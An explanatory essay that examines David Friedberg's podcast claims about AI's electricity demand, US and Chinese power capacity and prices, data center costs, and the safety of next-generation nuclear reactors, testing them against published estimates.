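# David Friedberg on AI's electricity demand, data centers and nuclear power

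## Who David Friedberg is and how electricity is measured

David Friedberg (born 1980) is a South African-American entrepreneur and investor, best known as one of the four hosts of the business podcast All-In. Since at least October 2024, he has argued on the show that artificial intelligence and automated industry will benefit countries that have cheap, plentiful electricity, and that the United States will need far more nuclear power to be one of them.

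Friedberg's career has mostly been in software and farming. He earned a degree in astrophysics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2001. As a student he worked part-time on mathematical models at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the federal laboratory that now produces the government's estimates of how much electricity data centers use. He joined Google in 2004 as one of its first 1,000 employees and worked on its advertising platform and on acquisitions. In 2006 he founded WeatherBill, which sold weather insurance online. It later became The Climate Corporation, which offered farmers insurance and field-by-field advice. In 2013 the seed company Monsanto announced that it would buy The Climate Corporation for about $1.1 billion. Friedberg then founded The Production Board, a holding company for food, agriculture and life-science businesses, with money from Google's parent,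 Alphabet. Since November 2023 he has also been full-time chief executive of one of those businesses, the plant breeder Ohalo.

All-In began in March 2020, with Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Sacks as Friedberg's co-hosts. By 2026 the podcast had more than a million YouTube subscribers. In July 2025 it co-hosted a summit in Washington where President Trump gave the first major AI speech of his second term.

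On March 25, 2026, Trump named Friedberg to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel that advises the president but has no power to make policy. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists him among thirteen appointees, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sacks is co-chair. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Names Tech Industry Leaders to PCAST* also lists Bob Mumgaard, who runs the fusion energy company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The council's brief from the White House covers emerging technologies and the American workforce and does not mention electricity. Friedberg's statements about power plants on the podcast are his own views, not the council's.

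### The argument

Most of the argument comes from one conversation in October 2024, available as Speak AI's machine transcript *Dueling Presidential interviews, SpaceX's big catch, Robotaxis, Uber buying Expedia?, Nuclear NIMBY*. Friedberg began with the claim that "as GDP per capita grows, energy consumption per capita grows." AI adds to that demand, and in October 2025 he expected "a huge need for power over the next 5 or 10 years", according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that scores the hosts' forecasts. He argued that as the economy becomes more digital and automated, the countries and businesses with cheaper and more abundant electricity will win. He thinks solar, wind and geothermal plants cannot be built fast enough to meet the demand, so a large part of the electricity has to come from nuclear reactors. Finally, he argued that the data centers should be built in the United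 States, because other countries will otherwise take the industry and its jobs. The evidence for this last point is thinner because it comes from an undated machine summary of a clip, Summify's *Friedberg's Datacenter Wake-Up Call*.

Some steps in Friedberg's argument can hold even if others fail. He said in 2024 that the shortage was coming "even pre all this crazy AI build out", so a slump in AI spending would weaken his case but not refute it. Someone could also accept all his claims about demand and cheap power but reject the nuclear step. Palihapitiya came close to this in the same conversation, when he said that better solar panels, storage and materials would do the job more safely, though he also denied that energy was holding back innovation at all.

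### A spoken record

The hosts advertise All-In as "insider takes on business, technology, and society". It is an unscripted conversation among four investors who often interrupt each other and cite figures from memory. Friedberg, for example, put China's nuclear plans at 300 gigawatts from 300 facilities "or whatever the number is". He had also already made a prediction about this market, and reminded listeners that his call for the year had been to buy uranium stocks.

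Machine transcription also adds errors. Speak AI's software turned "solar" into "tyler", and its transcript has Friedberg saying that 140 power reactors operate worldwide, when the true number is above 400. He may have misspoken, or the software may have dropped a digit; only the recording can settle it. The transcript numbers the speakers instead of naming them, and Speaker 1 is identifiable as Friedberg mainly because he answers when Calacanis calls on "Friberg". Transcripts with names can be worse, because the names may be wrong. StationLM's *Iran's Breaking Point, Trump's Greenland Acquisition, and Solving Energy Costs*, a digest of a January 2026 episode, credits Palihapitiya with a remark about making electricity costs "a pan-industrial problem". The remark fits Friedberg's proposal on household bills much better, so the labels are probably swapped.

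### Capacity and generation

Friedberg said in October 2024 that the United States would probably have to grow its energy production "by several terawatts over the next decade or 2". A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 gigawatts (GW), and both measure *capacity*, the most power that a plant, or all of a country's plants together, can deliver at one moment. *Generation* is the electricity plants produce over a period. For a country, the usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a billion of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill.

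Take a plant with a capacity of 1 GW, about the size of one large reactor. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full power all year the plant would produce

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

No plant runs at full power all year. A plant's *capacity factor* is its actual generation divided by what it would have produced if it had. American reactors run at above 90%, which gives about 8 TWh. A solar farm of the same capacity produces nothing at night and less than its rated power for much of the day. In a fairly sunny place its capacity factor is around 25%, which gives 2.2 TWh. Four such farms would match the yearly output of a plant that always ran at full power, but they would produce too much at noon and nothing at midnight. This matters for *baseload*, the level of demand present at all hours, which Friedberg most wants reactors to cover.

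The United States used about 4,100 TWh of electricity in 2024. An additional terawatt of reactors would produce some 8,000 TWh a year, roughly tripling the national supply. A terawatt of solar panels would add about half of what the country uses now. Friedberg's "several terawatts" is therefore a conceivable, if very ambitious, amount of solar capacity to add over two decades, but an enormous amount of nuclear capacity. He was speaking about electricity production in general when he used the figure, but in his next sentence he offered small reactors as perhaps the fastest way to get there.

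### Industrial and residential prices

Electricity prices also need care, because American factories pay roughly half the household rate. In the 2024 conversation, Friedberg imagined China heading for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour while Americans paid 20 cents. Twenty cents is much nearer to the American household rate than to the factory rate.

Households usually pay more per kilowatt-hour than factories, partly because delivering power to them takes more equipment. A large factory takes its power at high voltage, often from a line close to the main transmission network, and owns the equipment that steps the voltage down. Power for a house passes through a series of substations, local wires, transformers and meters, and the utility has to recover the cost of all of them from the few hundred kilowatt-hours the house uses in a month. Factories also tend to draw power steadily, while households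 concentrate their use in the same few hours, and the utility must build its network for that peak. Politics matters too, because regulators decide how much of the shared cost each class of customer bears. They can reverse the usual order by holding household rates down and charging businesses more, and Friedberg's later proposal moves in that direction.

Palihapitiya replied that generation in the United States already cost about 5 cents, and blamed the rest of the 20 cents on old infrastructure and corruption. The claim about corruption is his opinion, but generating electricity and delivering it are separate costs, so a country's electricity bills can be high even if its power plants generate electricity cheaply. The industrial price is more relevant to a contest over data centers and factories.

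### What a data center uses power for

An AI data center houses servers, most of which have several specialized chips, along with storage, network and cooling equipment. The servers use most of the electricity, mainly in their chips. Cooling is the next largest use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the servers leaves them as heat. Engineers measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness, which is the energy use of the whole building divided by that of the computing equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, puts the ratio at 1.145 for buildings that serve AI equipment and at 1.45 for all American data centers in 2024. Each kilowatt-hour of computing in an AI building therefore needs only about 0.15 more for cooling and electrical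 losses.

The servers stay on day and night. Training a large model, the stage in which it learns from data, can take weeks of continuous computing. The trained model then answers users' requests at all hours, which is called inference. The chips are expensive and last about five years on average, so an owner loses money whenever they sit idle, and idle chips still draw power.

"On" does not mean "at full power", however. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their computing capability on average over a year, but that inference servers will reach only 20% by 2030, because companies must install enough of them for the busiest moments. Their model then averages the two states:

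average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization)).

Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 kilowatts when idle, in line with the laboratory's assumption for idle machines. It averages 8.4 kilowatts when used for training and 3.6 when used for inference. If inference servers really draw 30% of their working power when idle and have 30% utilization, the inference average rises to 5.1 kilowatts. Nobody outside the companies has good measurements of idle draw or utilization. The laboratory's previous report, in 2024, assumed 40% utilization for inference, and the new one halved that on the advice of industry experts.

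Data centers do run almost constantly, but calling them a constant load oversimplifies how much power they draw. This misleads most when people quote data centers in gigawatts, because the grid connection a data center requests includes room for backup equipment and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of that capacity on average. Their central forecast for 2030 works out to an average draw of 74 GW, or 148 GW of grid connections for the same data centers.

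### Data centers' share of US electricity

US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to a June 2026 report by Smith and colleagues that excludes cryptocurrency mining. That was 14% more than in 2023. In their central case, use grows 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which would bring it to about 300 TWh this year. They expect 649 TWh by 2030, or 11.8% of the national total. Pushing every uncertain assumption in the same direction gives a range of 9.5% to 15.3% for the 2030 share.

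Other forecasters have reached similar estimates by different methods. The laboratory counts chips and servers shipped and multiplies by the power each one draws. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit of the electricity industry, instead counts buildings in operation, under construction and planned. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) forecasts a share of 9% to 17% by 2030. The low end assumes that many announced projects never happen. EPRI's scenarios range from 56 to 132 GW of computing equipment in 2030, compared with 35 to 44 GW in 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF expects a share of around 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026).

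The agreement is reassuring up to a point. Early in 2025 the International Energy Agency, using a method much like the Berkeley laboratory's, forecast only about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than the laboratory's current forecast. The difference comes largely from assumptions about chip shipments, which have been unstable. Recent market data cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues also assume that every custom AI chip American companies design is installed in the United States, though some are not. Their assumptions about inference affect the total more than either of these. The 30% case from the server example above raises the 2030 total from 649 to 782 TWh, the largest change in any of their single-factor scenarios.

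Data centers' share of national electricity use still looks likely to double within six years, which gives good support to Friedberg's forecast of a huge need for power. His older point about growth in general has at least as much support. Smith and colleagues use demand forecasts from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid to calculate that data centers will account for about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Everything else would add 926 TWh. The total increase is nearly 1,400 TWh, which about 160 GW of plants could supply if they ran continuously. That is a lot to build in six years, but it is less than a tenth of even two terawatts.

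## Does electricity limit AI, and does China have the advantage?

Friedberg bases his demand forecast on the link between GDP and energy use per person. According to Speak AI's transcript of the October 2024 conversation, he called AI "probably part of the GDP growth" and gave a figure of "several terawatts" without showing a calculation.

Rich countries use more energy per person than poor ones, but the link is weaker within a single rich country over time. American electricity demand was roughly flat for two decades up to the early 2020s while the economy grew, according to *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026), a Bloomberg article on Energy Connects. In China, electricity use has grown faster than the economy since 2020. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, summarizing a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), attributes a third of the growth in demand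 to the manufacture of solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. What a country makes seems to affect its electricity use about as much as how rich it is. That supports Friedberg's case in one way, since he wants the United States to reindustrialize, and factories and data centers both use a lot of power. Electricity also meets only 22% of America's final energy use, against 28% of China's, so a switch to electric cars and heating would raise demand even in a stagnant economy. But these changes alone would not bring the United States to several terawatts.

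His own figures also differ. In a July 2024 remark that All-In Predictions quotes, he said the United States had about 1 TW of capacity and would probably add one more by 2050. Three months later he said the country needed several more terawatts within two decades at most. The first figure is a projection and the second is his view of what the country needs, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but he never explained why the second was so much larger.

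### Ideas or power

Palihapitiya disagreed, saying, "I don't think energy is a limiting factor in our ability to innovate." His example was the model OpenAI had just released, code-named Strawberry, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. He said Microsoft, Google and Meta had not yet matched it because they were limited by "raw intellectual horsepower", not electricity. He expected "a plethora of solutions" by the time energy did become the limit.

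He was right about the example. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had both released models of the same kind by the end of January 2025, far too soon for any new power plant to have helped. But the example is about who can invent a new kind of model, while Friedberg was talking about how much AI and automated industry a country can run. Since 2024, power has become a limit on that in the United States.

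*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) is an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and data centers. It describes utilities that promise a customer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to deliver, about twice the old norm. The analysis estimates that the grid's spare capacity, after peak demand and required reserves, will run out by 2027. Supply is already tight in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia's data centers, where the auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that power, rather than chip supply, now limits the pace of American AI developers. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck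 on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the same premise.

Much of the delay is in connecting to the grid. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Since 2020, developers in PJM have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had signed connection agreements, largely because of late equipment or problems with permits or financing. This complicates Friedberg's remedy, because a new reactor that feeds the grid also needs transformers and permission to connect.

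Construction has nevertheless continued at a record pace. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. Developers get around the queue with *behind-the-meter power*, electricity generated on site without drawing on the public grid. The same analysts expect it to supply well over half of new data centers from 2028. The Dutch bank Rabobank counts more than 130 GW of such projects, over 80% of them gas. Fuel cells can be running in 90 days, while the largest turbines take three to seven years. Palihapitiya's "plethora of solutions" has therefore partly arrived, though mostly as gas power rather than the solar panels and batteries he had hoped for. Power shortages have made American data centers slower and more expensive to build, but the total is still growing quickly.

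### China's lead in capacity

In July 2024, Friedberg said China had about 3 TW of power capacity, three times as much as the United States, and would reach 8.7 TW by 2050. That forecast now looks too low. China added 543 GW in 2025 alone, according to Energy Connects, more than half the total he gave for the United States. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of AI data centers worldwide at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so China added about 18 times that amount during the year.

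BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3.4 TW of capacity over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that the government plans to add only 1.5 TW from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That would be a sharp slowdown from 2025, and China has beaten such targets before, reaching its 2030 goal for wind and solar capacity in 2024. China ended 2025 with almost 4 TW, so by about 2030 it would have roughly 5.4 TW under the government's plan and 7.3 TW under BloombergNEF's projection. BloombergNEF's ratio also implies that the United States will add nearly 0.6 TW, more than half of the extra terawatt that Friedberg expected there by 2050.

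These are all figures for capacity, and Friedberg slid from capacity to generation when he said that a second terawatt would "double our total electricity output". It would do so only if the new plants ran as many hours as the old ones. Most of China's new plants don't. About 434 GW of the 2025 additions were wind and solar, according to the software company NineTwoThree. If they average a capacity factor of 20%, they will produce

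434 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.20 ≈ 760 TWh a year.

Reactors of the same capacity would produce around 3,400 TWh. Still, the 760 TWh from one year's construction of two technologies is nearly a fifth of what the United States uses. The remaining 109 GW or so includes coal, gas and nuclear plants that can run at night.

Actual generation is a better measure of China's lead than capacity. China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, which Yew and Wen put at 2.4 times the American total, compared with a threefold gap in capacity. But China has about four times as many people, so it generates only about 60% as much electricity per person as the United States. The per-person figure is relevant because Friedberg's opening argument was about GDP per person.

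A data center developer cares more about how much of the supply is spare, and China's advantage is clearest there. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, says in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80% to 100%. American regional grids typically run at about 15%. This comparison probably overstates China's advantage if its margin counts solar panels at full rated power, since American planners heavily discount them. But China's margin also includes idle coal plants, which Fishman says it could turn on if renewables fell behind. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to exceed three times the world's data center demand. Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centers. Friedberg is right that China has more abundant electricity.

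### What factories pay

Friedberg also claims that Chinese electricity is much cheaper, but by 2024 he was in effect comparing American homes with Chinese factories. In 2022 he said that American manufacturers paid 11 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average for all American customers. In July 2024 he compared 17 to 25 cents in America with 7 to 9 in China, and that October he used 20 cents for America. These later American figures fit households, especially in expensive states, while his Chinese figures have all been in the industrial range. American factories paid about 8 cents on average in both 2022 and 2024, while households paid about 15 cents in 2022 and 16 in 2024.

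The mix-up also explains a 2022 claim, quoted by All-In Predictions, that industrial power in China was "30 to 40% cheaper". The midpoint of Friedberg's range for China, 7.5 cents, is 35% below the midpoint of his range for the US, 11.5 cents. But it is only about 6% below the 8 cents that American factories actually paid.

A better comparison puts China at 7.7 cents and the United States at 6.3. All-In Predictions cites a Pakistani energy website for these figures, but they come from the IEA. Dawn printed them in March 2025, along with 11.5 cents for the European Union and 4.7 for Norway, and named the agency's report *Electricity 2025* as the source. The IEA's own summary, *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, gives ratios instead of cents. It puts European prices in 2024 at double America's and 50% above China's, and Dawn's figures give similar ratios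 of 1.8 and 1.5. In 2025, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, European prices were again about twice American prices and about 50% above Chinese prices, which makes American power roughly a quarter cheaper than Chinese power for these customers.

"These customers" are large plants in energy-intensive industries, such as metals and chemicals, and the prices are estimates averaged over two large countries. A data center may pay more than a smelter, and a Chinese one in a province with surplus wind or coal power may pay less than the national average. The IEA's figures therefore don't prove that every American data center has cheaper electricity, but they rule out a fourfold Chinese advantage today. Friedberg, though, presented his 5 cents as a figure China was racing toward.

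He has been predicting that fall since 2022, in two versions. In one, China would build 140 nuclear stations over 30 years, and prices would drop from 7–8 cents as the stations came online "over the next decade". He said nuclear power itself should cost 4–5 cents, but All-In Predictions scores this as a forecast for Chinese industrial prices in general. In the other, 400 plants would bring the cost of electricity below 5 cents over a couple of decades.

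The arithmetic of the first version doesn't work. Friedberg said the 140 stations would raise China's total production capacity by 15% to 20%. Take the higher figure and suppose generation rises by as much. For every 100 units of existing power at 7.5 cents there would then be 20 new ones at 4.5 cents, and the average price would be

(100 × 7.5 + 20 × 4.5) ÷ 120 = 7.0 cents.

That is half a cent lower, and even this overstates the drop, because 4.5 cents for nuclear generation leaves out the cost of delivery. A much larger drop would have to come from the rest of the system, and there is little sign of one so far. The 2024 price of 7.7 cents was within the range Friedberg started from, and the IEA found industrial prices broadly stable in 2025. The forecast has not failed yet, because its decade runs until 2032.

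### The bill for a one-gigawatt data center

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. To show how much a price gap would matter, the table gives its yearly electricity bill under three pairs of prices. The third pair replaces the American industrial average with the 9 to 9.5 cents per kWh that Rabobank gives as the cost of grid power for data centers.

| Prices per kWh | Bill in China | Bill in the US | Cheaper country |
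|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg: 5¢ and 20¢ | $438 million | $1,752 million | China, by $1.3 billion |
| Dawn, from the IEA: 7.7¢ and 6.3¢ | $675 million | $552 million | US, by about $120 million |
| 7.7¢ and Rabobank's 9–9.5¢ | $675 million | $788–832 million | China, by $114–158 million |

The last row mixes two kinds of estimate, but it shows how easily the American advantage can reverse. With realistic prices, the gap is roughly $100 million to $200 million a year, and either country could be ahead. Data centers draw less power than their full connection allows, so all these figures should be proportionally smaller.

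The rest of the data center costs far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a site with 1 GW of computing equipment, all of it recent Nvidia servers, costs a total of $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical site of this size takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Subtracting the operating costs from the yearly total leaves about $7.6 billion for the chips, buildings and other up-front costs. The $120 million gap is less than 2% of that. Friedberg's $1.3 billion gap would be 17%, enough to influence where a company builds, but such a site can't be paying his 20 cents, because the electricity alone would then cost almost twice what Epoch AI estimates for all operating costs.

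In 2022 Friedberg argued that as factories automate, their output will "become a function of the price of electricity". Automation raises electricity's share of a factory's remaining costs, but it also raises the machines' share. AI data centers are about as automated as any industry, and their equipment costs matter much more than the price of electricity, so his argument fits aluminum smelters better than it fits AI.

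Waiting for power is a bigger problem than paying for it. If a company has its chips and building ready and the grid connection comes a year late, it loses most of a year's use of equipment that costs $7.6 billion a year. Ordering the chips later would reduce that loss, but the company would still miss out on the revenue, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put at tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt each year for a leading AI lab. Developers are eager to buy on-site power even though Rabobank estimates that it costs 10 to 16.5 cents per kWh, which could add $44 million to $657 million a year to the cost of grid power for a 1 GW site. Friedberg's case is therefore stronger when it is about how soon a country can supply power, and China is well ahead on that measure.

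### Abundant power, scarce chips

China doesn't have the largest AI data centers, as it should by now if abundant electricity decided the contest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. Cooling equipment has to remove the servers' heat, so it gives a good idea of how much computing a building can hold. They found four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They also saw signs that at least three were running, such as water vapor and moving fans.

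Next they estimated which chips were inside, using Huawei's sales and a four-month lag between sale and use. They arrived at about 113,000 chips, nearly all of them Ascend 910Cs. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common yardstick, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each have two and a half times as much as an H100. Horinger as a whole has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

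The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls, which have left its chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. A Chinese operator needs more than three Huawei 910Cs to replace one Nvidia B200. Cheap power can help pay to run the extra chips, but Huawei still has to make them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power.

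Chinese analysts describe the same asymmetry. According to a November 2025 article that the technology analyst Rui Ma published in translation, the United States lacks power, while China struggles to turn its power into computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concluded that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centers, despite China's reputation for cheaper electricity.

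This is strong evidence that electricity isn't the deciding factor today, but Friedberg was talking about "the next decades". A president could loosen export controls. ChinaTalk's comparison would change if Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's H200, and it leaves out the chips they already smuggle in or use in Malaysia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 without catching up. If chips became plentiful in China, its spare power would let it install them faster than American companies can.

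Palihapitiya's point about ideas also holds up fairly well. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that Chinese companies were only about six months behind the best Western ones, according to Energy Connects. A gap that small would be hard to explain if electricity or chips alone determined who leads.

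## The case for nuclear power and the objections to it

In October 2024 Friedberg said there was "no way to meet the energy demand without nuclear", according to Speak AI's transcript. He complained that nobody was building enough solar, wind or geothermal power, and he thought solar in particular would be hard to scale to a terawatt.

Palihapitiya replied that the country already relied on a nuclear reactor that "just happens to be millions of miles away", meaning the sun. He saw building a terawatt of solar as a materials problem that better computing would help solve. He also thought that batteries were arriving quickly and that breaking up the utilities would make the market more efficient.

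On speed, the evidence favors Palihapitiya. At the pace China set for wind and solar in 2025, a terawatt takes less than two and a half years. The United States is slower, but by the solar industry's own count it installed about 50 GW of panels in 2024. At a capacity factor of 20%, they produce

50 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.20 ≈ 88 TWh a year,

as much as eleven large reactors. The country finished one large reactor that year.

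The weather gives Friedberg a better argument. Suppose a data center needs 1 GW around the clock, or 24 GWh a day. In a sunny place, 4 GW of solar panels produce that on an average day, most of it within about ten hours, so batteries holding a little over 14 GWh can cover the remaining hours. But five cloudy days at half the usual output leave a gap of 60 GWh. Batteries to cover that gap would cost about four times as much and sit idle most of the year. A reactor keeps running through such weeks, which is why he wanted "a significant amount of baseload" from nuclear power. Gas plants do too, though, and most American developers are installing gas generation at their data centers.

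### How a reactor melts

Friedberg sorts reactors into four generations. Generation I covers the prototypes of the 1950s and 1960s. Most reactors now running belong to Generation II, as did those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Generation III reactors are safer versions of the same basic designs. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, has a water tank above the reactor that drains by gravity and can cool it for three days without power. Generation IV covers newer designs, many of which rely more on natural physical processes than on pumps to prevent overheating.

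Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods. The fuel stays hot because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay. This heat starts at 6% to 7% of full power and falls to about half a percent after a day. A reactor that supplies 1 GW of electricity makes about 3 GW of heat, so a day after shutdown it still gives off about 15 MW, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour.

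Pumps normally replace that water. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. The water boiled down until it no longer covered the fuel. At around 1,200°C, the fuel's metal tubes began to react rapidly with steam, producing more heat and hydrogen. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the water escaped through a stuck valve while operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. Chernobyl's reactor, by contrast, gained power as its cooling water boiled, and a surge destroyed it within seconds.

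### What "cannot melt down" covers

Friedberg said Generation IV reactors "do not have a meltdown possibility", and pointed to one that had started in China the previous December. This is the *pebble-bed reactor* plant at Shidao Bay. Its fuel is hundreds of thousands of graphite balls, each about 6 centimeters across and filled with tiny ceramic-coated uranium particles. Helium carries the heat away.

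If the helium stops flowing, the fuel heats up. Hotter uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, so the chain reaction dies down by itself. The remaining heat passes from ball to ball, through the graphite wall to the steel vessel, and from there to water-filled panels. The water circulates without pumps because warm water rises. The fuel stays below about 1,600°C, the temperature at which the coatings start to fail. Zhang and colleagues of Tsinghua University reported in the journal *Joule* in 2024 that they had tested this on the real plant by cutting the cooling to both of its reactors while each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. The reactors cooled down without any emergency system.

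Friedberg's claim is sound for this design and for the kind of accident that destroyed Fukushima, but it doesn't cover every way a reactor can release radioactivity. Air or water leaking into a hot pebble bed can corrode the graphite, and in 1986 a German pebble-bed plant released radioactive dust after fuel balls jammed in a pipe. Some other Generation IV designs use liquid sodium, which burns in air. Generation III reactors can still melt, though designers have made that much less likely. Friedberg called them "abundantly safe" and said China was building 100 of them, but his strongest safety claim applies to very little of that construction.

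The safety design also limits each reactor's output, because heat can escape on its own only if the reactor is small and its core spreads the heat through a large volume. The two reactors at Shidao Bay share a turbine of about 210 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take nearly ten reactors.

### Small reactors as a shortcut

A *small modular reactor* (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts and is built largely in a factory. The term describes size and manufacture, so an SMR can belong to Generation III or IV. Friedberg thought SMRs might be the fastest route in the United States because of how the country regulates utilities and how much power its states have over environmental law. In principle, a company can license one design and repeat it, and each unit needs less money up front. But a small plant still needs its own operators, guards and license, and it sells less electricity to cover those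 costs.

Friedberg said small modular reactors produce "tens of megawatts". At 50 megawatts each, one terawatt would take 20,000 of them. He was also unsure about timing, saying he didn't know "if they're actually gonna get turned on". He thought much larger plants might return if regulation changed.

Palihapitiya objected that the advanced SMRs "don't work yet", and that without a working one to inspect, nobody could test how it would fail. Friedberg answered that SMRs were operating in China, Russia and India, and that about 65 more were under construction outside the United States. Russia does have a floating plant with two small reactors, and China's Shidao Bay plant disproves Palihapitiya's claim that no next-generation reactor works abroad. India's small reactors, however, are mostly an old heavy-water design. Friedberg probably got the figure of 65 from the total number of reactors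 under construction worldwide, which was close to that but included reactors of all sizes. Palihapitiya was right about the American companies he had in mind, such as Kairos Power, which had signed a deal with Google that week.

Palihapitiya also doubted the deals. In a "take or pay" contract, the customer must pay for a working plant's output whether or not it takes the power. He said the technology companies' nuclear contracts paid out only if the reactor worked, the regulator approved it and several other conditions held. The contracts showed that buyers existed, but didn't provide the money to finish and test a design. Friedberg said he didn't know the terms. Palihapitiya's description fits a promise to buy future power. Amazon was a partial exception because it also invested in X-energy, the company designing its reactors. Meta has also since made nuclear deals. In *Inside Meta's massive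 nuclear push*, Lacey, Shah and Golin discuss whether those deals change the future of advanced reactors.

Palihapitiya called the older Generation II and III reactors "very safe" and said to build them "all day long". He and Friedberg disagreed mainly about unproven reactors and whether the country needed nuclear power at all.

### Who would live next to one

Sacks predicted that communities would refuse reactors of any size, and he didn't want one near his own home. He called support for nuclear power a "luxury belief" because wealthy people could favor it knowing that the plants would go to poor or working-class towns. He also expected an accident eventually, whatever the engineers promised. But he said he wouldn't stop a town that wanted a reactor, or oppose one in the desert.

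Friedberg compared this to banning airplanes because they might crash into houses. He thought people confused power plants with nuclear weapons, and he accused Sacks of "fear mongering" without data. He accepted that there might be "a low probability of a high risk event" but said the progress was worth that risk. He expected economic need to eventually overcome local resistance, and warned that otherwise America might become "the Luddite state". When Calacanis asked whether tax breaks could win over the neighbors, Friedberg said he hadn't thought much about it.

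That was a weak answer, because Sacks's point was about consent. A reactor can be good for the country and still be bad for the town that hosts it. Sacks exaggerated when he said nobody would want to live within 200 miles, since tens of millions of Americans already live within 50 miles of a reactor. But the projects that have moved fastest since 2024 are restarts of closed plants in places that have lived with a reactor for decades, so they don't show whether a new community would accept one. A better test may come in Kentucky, which has never had a commercial nuclear plant. *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (Patel, 2026) reports a plan for up to six large reactors in Lewis County.

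### The death toll

To support his case, Friedberg said there had been three incidents in the history of nuclear power. He said no one died at Three Mile Island, one person died at Fukushima, and 46 died at Chernobyl, where 15 people got thyroid cancer. There have been more than three accidents, including one in 1961 that killed the three operators of a small army reactor in Idaho. The transcript also gives the number of operating reactors as 140, which may be a mishearing of 440, roughly the International Atomic Energy Agency's count at the time.

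He was right about Three Mile Island. Japan's government has attributed one Fukushima worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, found no health effects directly attributable to it. But Japanese authorities also link more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to hardships after the disaster, including the evacuation of frail and elderly people.

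Friedberg's Chernobyl figures seriously understate thyroid cancer because he gave the number of deaths as the number of cases. UNSCEAR counted more than 6,000 cases by 2005 among people exposed as children or teenagers, 15 of them fatal. His total of 46 probably adds those 15 deaths to the official count of 31 early deaths among workers and firefighters. That total leaves out cancers that nobody can trace individually to the accident. In 2005 the World Health Organization and its partners projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people.

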